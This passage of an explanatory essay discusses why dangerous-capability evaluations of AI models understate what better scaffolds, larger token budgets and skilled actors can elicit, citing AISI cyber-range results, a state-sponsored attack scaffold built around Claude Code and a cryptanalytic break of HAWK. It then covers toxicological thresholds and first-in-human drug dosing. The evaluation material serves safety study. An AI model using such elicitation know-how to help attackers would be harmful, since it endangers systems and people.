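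These numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. Davidson and colleagues' advice on safety testing has dated less. They recommended treating any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, and suggested a safety buffer, meaning that developers apply safeguards before a model reaches the level thought dangerous.

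### What larger computing budgets reveal

The easiest part of R to vary is the computation a model uses while working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has varied it over a wide range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study focused on five benchmarks and six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The results on hacking came from earlier AISI tests with a partly different set of models.

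Every model in the core study ran in the same simple scaffold, a loop called ReAct in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. McFadyen and colleagues relaxed the usual limits. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the hacking tests. When the transcript grew too long, the model's own summary replaced the older part. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the core runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it got only an acknowledgement. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

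| Benchmark | Usual budget in published tests (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
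| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The large gains varied a lot between models, at 11.7 ± 11.0 points for FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. For the two software benchmarks, the gain is measured from the top of the published range, which is already a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports an increase of about 25 percent on software tasks by 10 million. Whether extra budget seems to matter therefore depends on the evaluator's starting budget.

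Evaluators would like to see scores stop rising as the budget grows, because M might then be close to C(R). McFadyen and colleagues counted growth as weak if, at the largest budget, the score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, but all six were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget. AISI had tested ten models on capture-the-flag tasks, where a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden string, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

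A model whose scores have levelled off as its token budget grows may still do better if the tokens are used differently. On HealthBench, giving an attempt about 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points. When McFadyen and colleagues instead divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of cases with an answer above their cutoff rose from 50 to 78 percent. A user would need some way to pick out the best of the ten answers to benefit from this.

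A model gains more from retrying when it can check its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 without that feedback. Someone attacking a computer usually gets such feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or doesn't, while someone using a model's advice for a slow laboratory procedure may wait weeks for it. The same number of tokens can therefore add much more capability in one dangerous field than in another.

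Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who kept using the method that worked best on older models could underestimate newer ones.

### Long tasks run out of budget first

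AISI also compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any AI agent had needed to complete it. The comparison covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The relationship was approximately

tokens = k × (human time)^b

where k is a constant and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long costs an agent twice as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That is steeper than the formula, which would multiply the tokens by at most 60 between a minute and an hour, so the rule should be taken loosely.

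A fixed token budget therefore excludes the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could.

The effect shows up in a common measure of progress, the 80 percent time horizon. This is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in that suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the second figure is an extrapolation. Under the formula, 20 times as many tokens would have lengthened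 the horizon at least 20 times if tokens had been the only obstacle. It grew about sevenfold, so the models probably had other weaknesses that more tokens did not fix.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The program around a model, called its scaffold, can matter as much as its token budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The first scaffold was the ReAct loop, the second had the model plan, act and rate its progress in separate roles, and the third had it write a complete plan before carrying it out.

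On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in the ReAct loop and 84 percent with separate roles. These scores exclude attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the difference from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

Starace had registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the difference between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for the small model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. A developer can't assume that the elicitation gap will close by itself as models improve.

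The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. In Starace's regression, the two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. This makes it hard to tell which loop is best, but it matters little to a hazard analyst, because an outsider can change the tools as easily as the loop. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model to control costs, so even the best scores here are probably well below C(R).

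Readers of published evaluations often can't correct for choices like these. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only about 21 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

### Who could supply the missing performance

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) name three main sources of later capability gains that don't come from a better base model. Their classification helps an analyst work out who could make those gains.

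Inference gain comes from using more computation on each task, so anyone who can pay for the computation can get it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain capabilities from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developing a good scaffold takes expertise, but anyone can copy it once the method is public.

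Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified weapons research, a collection of undisclosed software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. The developer can estimate inference gain by buying more computation, and systems gain by trying every scaffold it knows of, but it can't measure C(R) when R includes an archive it has never seen.

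The evidence on asset gain is thin. To show that the gain might be large, Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. That number appears to come from fine-tuning on cleaned-up scientific papers, which weren't secret. Comparing models directly in that case supported a gain of more than 67-fold. The figure above 1,000 came from a fitted line, the same method that produced the 1.2 million figure.

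One objection is that the base model still limits what these improvements can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level does not rise. This is a good reply for hazard analysis, since a hazard depends partly on how many people have access to the capability.

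They also suggest that developers stop trying to find the absolute limit of a model's capabilities and instead ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, which amounts to C(R) with a deadline. Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer could anticipate everything even then, but this question is at least about something definite. C(R) differs between a teenager and an intelligence agency, so an analyst may need a separate estimate for each.

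### Eliciting an ability and creating one

It is hard to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from giving it a new one, as step-by-step reasoning showed. Li and Liu (2026) propose a way to do so in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, they ask whether it could produce a behaviour in practice, with finite amounts of sampling, search and training. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that adds new behaviours to the set is creation.

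Training can make an old ability look new. Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, a and b, the ideal result of such training is

q(a) / q(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

Here p is the probability of an answer before training, q is its probability afterwards, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model writes one working exploit for every 10,000 that fail, and the difference in reward between the two divided by β is 7, training raises the odds of a working exploit to about 1 to 9. At 9.2 the odds are even, and at 12 they are 16 to 1 in favour. The model could already write a working exploit once in 10,000 tries, but somebody who looked at only one answer from before training and one from afterwards would think it had learned to do so in training.

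Sampling whole answers will almost never reveal abilities that depend on a long series of unlikely steps. Reaching those abilities takes tools, feedback on each step, or a search that saves promising partial solutions. Other abilities need information that the model lacks.

A hazard analyst estimating the worst possible harm doesn't need to know whether fine-tuning created an ability or elicited it. C(R) includes any ability that can be obtained with R, and an attack does the victim the same harm either way. The distinction is useful for choosing tests. An exploit that a model writes once in 10,000 tries has a 95 percent chance of turning up at least once in 30,000, so an evaluator with an automatic checker can find it by sampling. Sampling would be a poor test for an ability that depends on a long series of unlikely steps, and failing to find one that way would be very weak evidence that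 the model lacks it.

Li and Liu report no experiments, and their boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one depends on how much computing power is available. Two evaluators with different amounts of computing power could therefore disagree about whether the same improvement was elicitation or creation.

### HAWK and the second Mythos checkpoint

Two results from 2026 involve the same product name, Claude Mythos Preview, but are different kinds of evidence. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that researchers had found with the model. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard.

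The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026). Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack is expected to take about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server against HAWK-256, a smaller version of the scheme. No system in use was affected, but HAWK's developer withdrew it from the competition, as Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

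Mythos Preview dates from April, so this gain most likely came from how people used the model, not from new training. Inference gain clearly played a part, given the 60 hours of work, and so did systems gain. According to a comment beneath the blog post *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), the scaffold had several worker agents that reviewed the literature extensively, and the attack emerged from a discussion between them. Restricted assets had no obvious role, because HAWK's design was public.

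Persistence mattered too, at least in a companion project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, but at first it tended not to try. Willison (2026) reproduces the researchers' prompts, including one in which they complain that models "think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". According to the comment on Schneier's post, the model refined its attack over three days and a billion output tokens after a last message of encouragement. That is 400 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows per task when it compares models over time. An evaluator who had accepted the first reply would have recorded a failure and mistaken the model's tendency not to try, which is a propensity, for the limit of its capability.

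Any analyst listing the dangers of a model good at mathematics and programming would probably have included codebreaking, so the unknown in the HAWK case was how good the model would be at it. The result shows that C(R) was high enough to break HAWK when R consisted of roughly $100,000, a good scaffold and researchers able to recognise a promising result, but it doesn't show what someone with $100 could have done.

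The other result came from AISI, which tested one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's parameters) of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both ranges simulate small company networks with no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

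The model itself had changed, so the Cooling Tower result is not another example of better elicitation. Each checkpoint has its own C(R). The 3 successes in 10 raised M for the newer checkpoint but set no lower bound for the older one, which may or may not have been able to finish Cooling Tower with a better scaffold. The HAWK attack is a reason to re-examine a model already in use, and the Cooling Tower result is a reason to treat an updated checkpoint as a new system even when its name stays the same.

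### Whether the gap has narrowed

The elicitation gap is arguably smaller than it was with GPT-3. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This training rewards the habits that users once had to discover by hand, so outsiders should find less untapped capability at a similar cost per task. For work that is hard to check, an analyst could assume that better elicitation would bring a model up to its level on comparable checkable tasks, and then ask whether that level would be dangerous.

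Some of the AISI results fit this view. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget among separate attempts, and they tended to gain less from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. But they gained more from large token budgets, and in Starace's comparison the most capable Anthropic model's performance on hard questions varied the most between scaffolds. Reinforcement learning may have closed the part of the gap that came from poor prompting while widening the part that comes from long, expensive runs.

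Much of the disagreement is about R. People who think the gap is small tend to exclude very large spending on inference as impractical. They may well be right about C($10), but the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay. C(R) can also rise without any new invention. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive.

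Another weakness of the estimate from checkable tasks is that nobody knows how well performance on them carries over to messier work. Anyone who believes that M is already close to C(R) must also believe that today's evaluators are about as good at elicitation as everyone who will ever work on the model. This is a strong assumption for an open-weight model, since people can keep experimenting with it for years.

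### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can't try everything, so they have to stop testing at some point. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder. This would prevent evaluators from mistaking a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. But the plateau on HealthBench disappeared when McFadyen and colleagues spent the tokens differently, so evaluators would have to find a plateau under several methods before relying on it much.

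Goemans and colleagues describe a different stopping point, which is to spend as much as the actor of concern could. An evaluator can match an individual with a subscription, but matching a government is much harder. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of time horizons and gave the rest lighter treatment. A state agency could put a whole team on one model for a year. AISI hopes to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would help with inference gain, but such forecasts can't account for scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

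Until there is a rule for when to stop looking for a better scaffold, evaluators can at least publish R next to the score: the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the scaffolds and tools, the engineering time, and whether performance was still rising when the money ran out. An analyst could then see which users the test did and did not represent.

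## How toxicology handles substances without toxicity data

Chemists can now detect thousands of substances in food at very low concentrations, and nobody has tested most of them for toxicity. Some are impurities, some form when ingredients react or break down, and others migrate from packaging. Testing every one on animals would be slow and expensive, but food regulators still have to decide which could be dangerous. Toxicologists have therefore developed ways to set limits for untested substances using what they know about tested ones.

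### From an animal test to a human limit

Hartung writes in *Thresholds of Toxicological Concern* that almost all toxicologists accept Paracelsus's principle that the dose makes the poison. A dose is the amount of a substance that a body receives, usually measured in milligrams (mg) or micrograms (μg, thousandths of a milligram) per kilogram of body weight per day. Exposure is people's contact with the substance in ordinary life. For food, assessors express exposure in the same units as dose, so they can compare it directly with doses from animal tests.

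In a typical test, researchers give several groups of animals different daily doses and compare them with a group that gets none. Suppose rats receive 10, 50 or 250 mg/kg a day, and only those on 250 develop liver damage. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which researchers observed no harm, here 50 mg/kg. Harm could begin at any dose between 50 and 250. It could also begin below 50, because rare effects may not appear in a small group. If a dose harms one rat in 20, a group of ten has a 60 percent chance of including no harmed rats.

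To set a limit for people, toxicologists normally divide the NOAEL by 100. The first factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the second allows for some people being more sensitive than others (Yamada, Kurimoto and colleagues, 2021, *Development of a New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Database*). In the rat example, the limit would be 0.5 mg/kg a day, or 30 mg a day for a 60 kg person. Because the factors multiply, the limit would still protect people if the average person were 15 times as sensitive as a rat, provided that the most sensitive people were less than about 7 times as sensitive as the average.

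Toxicologists often add further factors when the data are weak. Yamada and colleagues divided by 3 if even the lowest dose had caused harm, and by up to 6 if the study was too short to show the effects of long-term intake.

All of this assumes a dose below which a substance does no harm. *Thresholds and Endocrine Disruptors* (Demeneix, Vandenberg and colleagues, 2020) calls that assumption "neither provable nor disprovable". A study with a limited number of animals can't distinguish a harmless dose from one that rarely does harm.

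### Deriving a limit for a substance that nobody has tested

The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) is an exposure below which an untested substance of known structure is unlikely to cause harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has detailed rules for using it, which More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, set out. The main limits come from work that Munro and colleagues published in 1996. They collected 2,941 NOAELs for 613 chemicals, including pesticides, drugs, food ingredients and industrial chemicals, and then proceeded as follows:

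1. For each chemical, they took the lowest suitable NOAEL, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm.
2. If it came from a study shorter than a long-term one, they divided it by 3.
3. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure.
4. In each class, they found the 5th percentile, the value that only 5 percent of the NOAELs fall below.
5. They divided this value by 100.

The classes come from a scheme that Cramer, Ford and Hall published in 1978. A chemist answers up to 33 questions in order, mostly about chemical structure, until one assigns the substance to a class. Cramer and colleagues tried the scheme on 81 chemicals with known toxicity. NOAELs were generally highest in Class I and lowest in Class III, although the ranges overlapped.

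| Cramer class | Kind of structure | Chemicals in the data | 5th percentile NOAEL (mg/kg a day) | Limit (μg/kg a day) | Limit for a 60 kg person (μg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Simple, and the body processes it efficiently | 137 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 |
| II | Less innocuous than Class I, without the warning signs of Class III | 28 | 0.9 | 9 | 540 |
| III | No strong reason to presume safety, or features that suggest toxicity | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 90 |

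For Class III, the calculation is

0.15 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.0015 mg/kg = 1.5 μg/kg

1.5 μg/kg × 60 kg = 90 μg a day

An untested Class III substance has about a 5 percent chance of having a NOAEL below 0.15 mg/kg, if it resembles the chemicals in the data. Whether such a substance would harm people at the limit also depends on how much more sensitive they are than the animals. For example, a NOAEL of 0.03 mg/kg would still be 20 times the limit, instead of the usual 100, so people would be harmed only if they were more than 20 times as sensitive as the animals.

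Organophosphates, a group that includes many insecticides and nerve agents, and the related carbamates have a stricter limit of 0.3 μg/kg a day, or 18 μg a day for a 60 kg person. The 5th percentile NOAEL for organophosphates was about ten times lower than for other substances that damage nerves.

The other limit, for substances that might react with DNA, is 0.0025 μg/kg, or 0.15 μg a day. Toxicologists usually don't assume that these substances have a safe dose, because a single mutation could in principle start a cancer. They derived this limit from a database of carcinogens, choosing a level at which the lifetime cancer risk would be below one in a million for almost all of them.

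### Substances the limits do not cover

EFSA doesn't allow assessors to use the TTC if the law requires toxicity tests, as it does for the active ingredient of a pesticide, or if enough data already exist to assess the substance directly. It also excludes several groups of substances.

| Excluded group | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Inorganic substances and metals | The data cover organic chemicals, and some metals build up in the body |
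| Organosilicon substances | The 1996 data contain none |
| Proteins | The data don't represent them, and the limits don't cover allergies |
| Nanomaterials | The data don't represent them, and particle size can affect toxicity |
| Radioactive substances | Radiation does damage that chemical structure doesn't predict |
| Aflatoxin-like, azoxy and N-nitroso substances, and benzidines | Many are very potent carcinogens |
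| Steroids | They can act as hormones at very low doses |
| Substances that accumulate in the body, such as dioxins | Small daily intakes add up over years |

Potent carcinogens are a concern even at intakes below the strictest limit, 0.0025 μg/kg a day. In *Identification of the substances from the Carcinogenic Potency Database (CPDB)* (2016), an EFSA panel looked for the carcinogens of particular concern below that limit.

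Substances are sometimes excluded from the TTC more because data are missing than because there is evidence of danger. Yamada and colleagues calculated limits for 18 organosilicon compounds that ranged from 16.7 to 1,670 μg/kg a day, all well above the Class III limit. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines as well, but now allows assessors to use the TTC for them. Only 2 of 57 hydrazines exceeded a one-in-a-million cancer risk at the strictest limit.

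### One intake, three results

An assessor with an untested substance works through the possibilities from the strictest limit to the loosest:

1. If the substance belongs to an excluded group, the assessor can't use the TTC.
2. If it might react with DNA, the limit for a 60 kg person is 0.15 μg a day.
3. If it is an organophosphate or a carbamate, the limit is 18 μg.
4. Otherwise, the limit is 90 μg for Class III, 540 μg for Class II and 1,800 μg for Class I.

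There may be no experiments to consult for the second step. Assessors can use computer models that predict DNA reactivity from structure, and More and colleagues recommend using at least two independent models. An assessor can also start by comparing the intake with 0.15 μg. If the intake is lower and the substance isn't in an excluded group, the assessor doesn't need to work out whether the substance reacts with DNA or which class it belongs to.

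Suppose a 60 kg adult consumes 20 μg a day of an untested substance. If it is an ordinary Class III substance, the intake is less than a quarter of the 90 μg limit and the substance passes. If it is an organophosphate, it narrowly fails, since the limit is 18 μg. If the models suggest that it reacts with DNA, the intake is 133 times the limit. If a substance fails, the assessor needs other evidence, such as toxicity tests, before concluding whether it is harmful.

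Body weight can also change the result. A 12 kg toddler who consumes the same 20 μg takes in about 1.7 μg/kg, above the Class III limit of 1.5 μg/kg. EFSA asks for extra care with infants younger than 16 weeks, whose livers and kidneys clear some substances two to three times more slowly than an adult's.

The intake itself is an estimate. EFSA's assessors typically combine the average concentration in a food with the amount eaten by someone at the 95th percentile of consumption. Serafimova, Coja and Kass (2021), in *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety*, describe estimating exposure accurately as one of the biggest practical challenges, because people may get the same substance from food, drinking water and veterinary medicines. For example, an assessor who counted 20 μg from food but missed 80 μg from other sources would wrongly pass a Class III substance.

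### When the structure is unknown too

The assessor needs to know a substance's structure to choose a limit, and its intake to compare with that limit. But chemical analysis of food or packaging often detects substances that nobody can identify.

More and colleagues allow assessors to treat the unknown components of a partly identified mixture as if they reacted with DNA, but only if assessors have enough information to show that the mixture contains nothing from the excluded groups. The total intake of all the unknown components must then stay below 0.0025 μg/kg a day. If assessors can also rule out DNA-reactive substances, organophosphates and carbamates, they can use the Class III limit, which is 600 times higher, without identifying any of the unknown components.

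EFSA took a similar approach to recycled plastic bottles. People may have stored almost anything in a bottle before recycling it, so EFSA assumed a worst case for contamination of the incoming plastic. The recycling process has to remove enough contamination to keep a consumer's intake of any contaminant below the strictest limit. For a 60 kg adult who drinks two litres a day from recycled bottles, that allows at most 0.075 μg of a contaminant per litre. This approach works without identifying the contaminants, but it requires measuring how well the process cleans the plastic.

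Assessors who apply the 0.15 μg limit to an unknown substance still need some evidence about where it came from or what it could be, because it could be one of the potent carcinogens for which even 0.15 μg is too much. *Laccase-Mediated Fabrication of Food Packaging Films* (2026), a review of packaging research, therefore goes too far when it recommends the limit for completely unknown substances that migrate from packaging, to "comprehensively exclude mutagenic risks".

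### How stable the limits are

A threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) is based on the odds of harm for a class of substances, and those odds depend on which chemicals are in the data. Yamada and colleagues compared the 1996 limits with limits from five other datasets, including a new one of 656 industrial chemicals tested mostly in Japan. Only 82 of those 656 were in the 1996 data, so the new dataset was a fairly independent check on the 1996 limits.

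| Collection | Class I limit (μg/kg a day) | Class III limit (μg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Munro and colleagues, 1996 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Industrial chemicals, mostly Japanese tests | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Industrial chemicals, German database | 32.2 | 1.1 |
| Cosmetics | 42 | 7.9 |
| Food chemicals, EFSA database | 17 | 1.5 |
| Antimicrobials | 27 | 1.2 |

The Class III limit is consistent apart from the higher figure for cosmetics, but the Class I limit varies much more. The accepted Class I limit of 30 μg/kg would be only about 30 times lower than the 5th percentile NOAEL in the Japanese data, and toxicologists normally want a factor of 100. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the Japanese testing programme may have favoured chemicals already under suspicion. They also divided most of the study results by 6 because the studies lasted less than 12 weeks, which further lowered the limit calculated from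 the Japanese data.

According to Serafimova and colleagues, the EFSA food data confirm that the Class I and Class III limits are protective. The case is stronger for Class III. The 90 percent confidence interval for the Class I limit ran from 187 to 2,190 μg a day for a 60 kg person, which includes the accepted 1,800 μg but also limits almost ten times stricter.

Class II has the least support because it contains only 28 chemicals, so its 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. EFSA's scientific committee recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II substances as Class III, then restored the separate limit after a joint workshop with the World Health Organization. The European Union's scientific committee for cosmetics still merges the two classes, according to *The TOXIN knowledge graph* (2025).

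Limits can rise considerably when researchers choose narrower data. For *Characterization of medical device constituents* (2025), Builee, Kennedy and colleagues started with more than 15,000 substances found in medical devices and kept 790 that had suitable data and didn't appear to damage genes. They proposed limits of 112 μg/kg a day for exposures of up to 30 days, 111 for up to a year and 41 for longer. The last is 27 times the Class III limit. Some of the difference is reasonable, since they left out drugs and other pharmacologically active substances. They were also less cautious than Munro and colleagues, because if no study of a given length had found harm from a substance, they used the highest dose tested. Most of Builee and Kennedy's team work for device manufacturers, testing laboratories or consultancies, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis before regulators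 rely on it.

Even a perfect collection of standard NOAELs would miss some kinds of harm. The strictest limit covers substances that cause mutations, but Serafimova and colleagues note that it wasn't designed for substances that change the number of chromosomes in a cell. Some researchers also report that certain hormone-disrupting chemicals have effects at low doses that don't appear at higher ones. If so, a study that tested only high doses could produce an unsafe NOAEL, which would undermine limits for tested and untested substances equally.

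An international workshop in 2025 reaffirmed the main limits, according to *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics* (2026). Participants also discussed separate limits for specific harms (such as damage to the nervous system), limits for concentrations inside the body, and ranges of uncertainty instead of single cutoffs.

### A longer set of questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written a more detailed replacement for the 1978 questions. Food Safety, a trade magazine, reported its release in July 2025. The new version sorts substances into six classes instead of three, each with its own limit, using a database of more than 3,100 substances. According to FDA's *Expanded Decision Tree*, users need expertise in organic chemistry and metabolism, but the agency is developing an automated version that would classify a substance in minutes.

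In *The Expanded Decision Tree* (Stice, 2025), two outside chemists tried the new questions on a separate set of substances. One classified 87 percent correctly and the other 91 percent, and ambiguous wording caused a 6 percent error rate for each. These figures measure how often trained people follow the questions correctly. FDA separately examined how well the resulting classes match substances' real toxicity by comparing the range of harmless doses in each class.

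The trial also exposed a fault in the order of the questions. The sixth question was supposed to identify certain potent toxins and put them in the three most dangerous classes. If a toxin also contained a common nitrogen or sulphur group, the third question could put it in a safer class first, and the chemist would never reach the sixth. The FDA added cross-checks so that a substance's most toxic feature determines its class.

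After an external review, the agency also made explicit that the tool excludes proteins, inorganic substances and "substances with undefined structures" (FDA, 2025). The extra classes therefore improve the limits for substances with known structures but don't help with an unidentified substance in a plastic bottle.

### Reading across from a similar substance

Read-across is a more precise alternative to the TTC that uses data on one or a few closely related substances. Its premise is that similar substances have similar properties and effects (Cronin and Schultz, 2026, *Read-across for toxicological data gap filling*). The assessor finds a well-tested source substance, explains why the untested target should behave like it, and applies the source's toxicity data to the target.

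Read-across can justify much higher intakes than the TTC. If a close relative of an untested Class III substance has a NOAEL of 100 mg/kg a day, dividing by 100 gives a limit of 1 mg/kg a day, or 60 mg for a 60 kg person. That is about 670 times the TTC of 90 μg a day. A mistake is also more dangerous, because the limit no longer comes from near the toxic end of the range for hundreds of chemicals.

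Structural similarity can be misleading because a small change in structure sometimes causes a large change in effect, which toxicologists call an activity cliff. Hexane and heptane are both simple chains of carbon and hydrogen, and heptane is one carbon longer. The body converts hexane into a compound that damages nerves, but it produces much less of the corresponding compound from heptane. An assessor who read across from heptane to hexane would miss the nerve damage.

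Computer scores of chemical similarity tend to miss activity cliffs because they don't account for how a substance causes harm. Cronin and Schultz recommend adding biological evidence, such as tests on cells that show whether two substances act in the same way. Metabolism is harder to compare because toxicologists often can't confirm which toxic products the body makes from a substance, or how quickly. Cronin and Schultz say there is limited knowledge of how common activity cliffs are, and expect them to be a particular problem for complex long-term effects on organs.

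Regulators have rejected a significant proportion of the read-across cases that companies submitted. Cronin and Schultz attribute this to poor justification of similarity, a lack of good data on source substances and weak assessment of uncertainty. They want regulators to state how much uncertainty they will tolerate for each purpose. Replacing a required animal test, for example, would require more certainty than choosing which substances to test first. They suggest deriving these levels from past cases that regulators accepted. This would make decisions more consistent, but somebody would still have to test the target substances to show that the accepted predictions were correct.

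### Choosing the first human dose of a drug

Before the first human trial of a drug, developers have tested it on animals and cells but don't know what it does in a person. To choose a starting dose, they commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed adverse effects in animals (the NOAEL), convert it to an equivalent human dose and divide by a safety factor of at least 10. The conversion is necessary because larger animals generally need less of a drug per kilogram for the same effect. A monkey's dose per kilogram is usually multiplied by about 0.32.

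In 2006, a large margin of this kind failed in a trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells, and activates them without the second signal they normally need. TeGenero hoped the drug would multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions.

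*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks. This dose, the highest tested, became the NOAEL. Volunteers in the trial received 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less. Even after the monkey dose was converted for body size, to about 16 mg/kg, the volunteers' dose was 160 times lower.

Six healthy men received infusions of the drug in London on 13 March 2006. Within minutes, their T cells began to release large amounts of cytokines, molecules that cause inflammation. All six developed multiple organ failure and needed intensive care. They survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land* (2024), a review of antibody engineering.

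One early explanation was that the CD28 receptor differed slightly between monkeys and people, so the antibody attached less strongly in monkeys. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* (2018) reports that later work disproved this by finding the receptors identical. The likelier explanation is that the receptor appears on different cells in the two species. In people, TGN1412 also activates effector memory T cells, which release inflammatory cytokines, and the corresponding monkey cells carry CD28 differently.

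A safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals to the same effect. The monkeys had no comparable reaction even at the highest dose, so their NOAEL gave no information about the dose at which the reaction would begin in people. Dividing by 5,000 might have protected the volunteers, but TeGenero could not have derived that number from the monkey data. The one small warning was a moderate rise in cytokine levels in some of the treated monkeys.

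Developers can instead start from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). They estimate it partly from experiments on human cells and partly from how strongly the drug attaches to its target. In the simplest model, the fraction of receptors that a drug occupies is

occupancy = C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. At ten times K, the drug occupies 91 percent of them, and at a tenth of K it occupies 9 percent. For a drug that strongly activates immune cells, a developer would start near the low end, however well monkeys had tolerated it.

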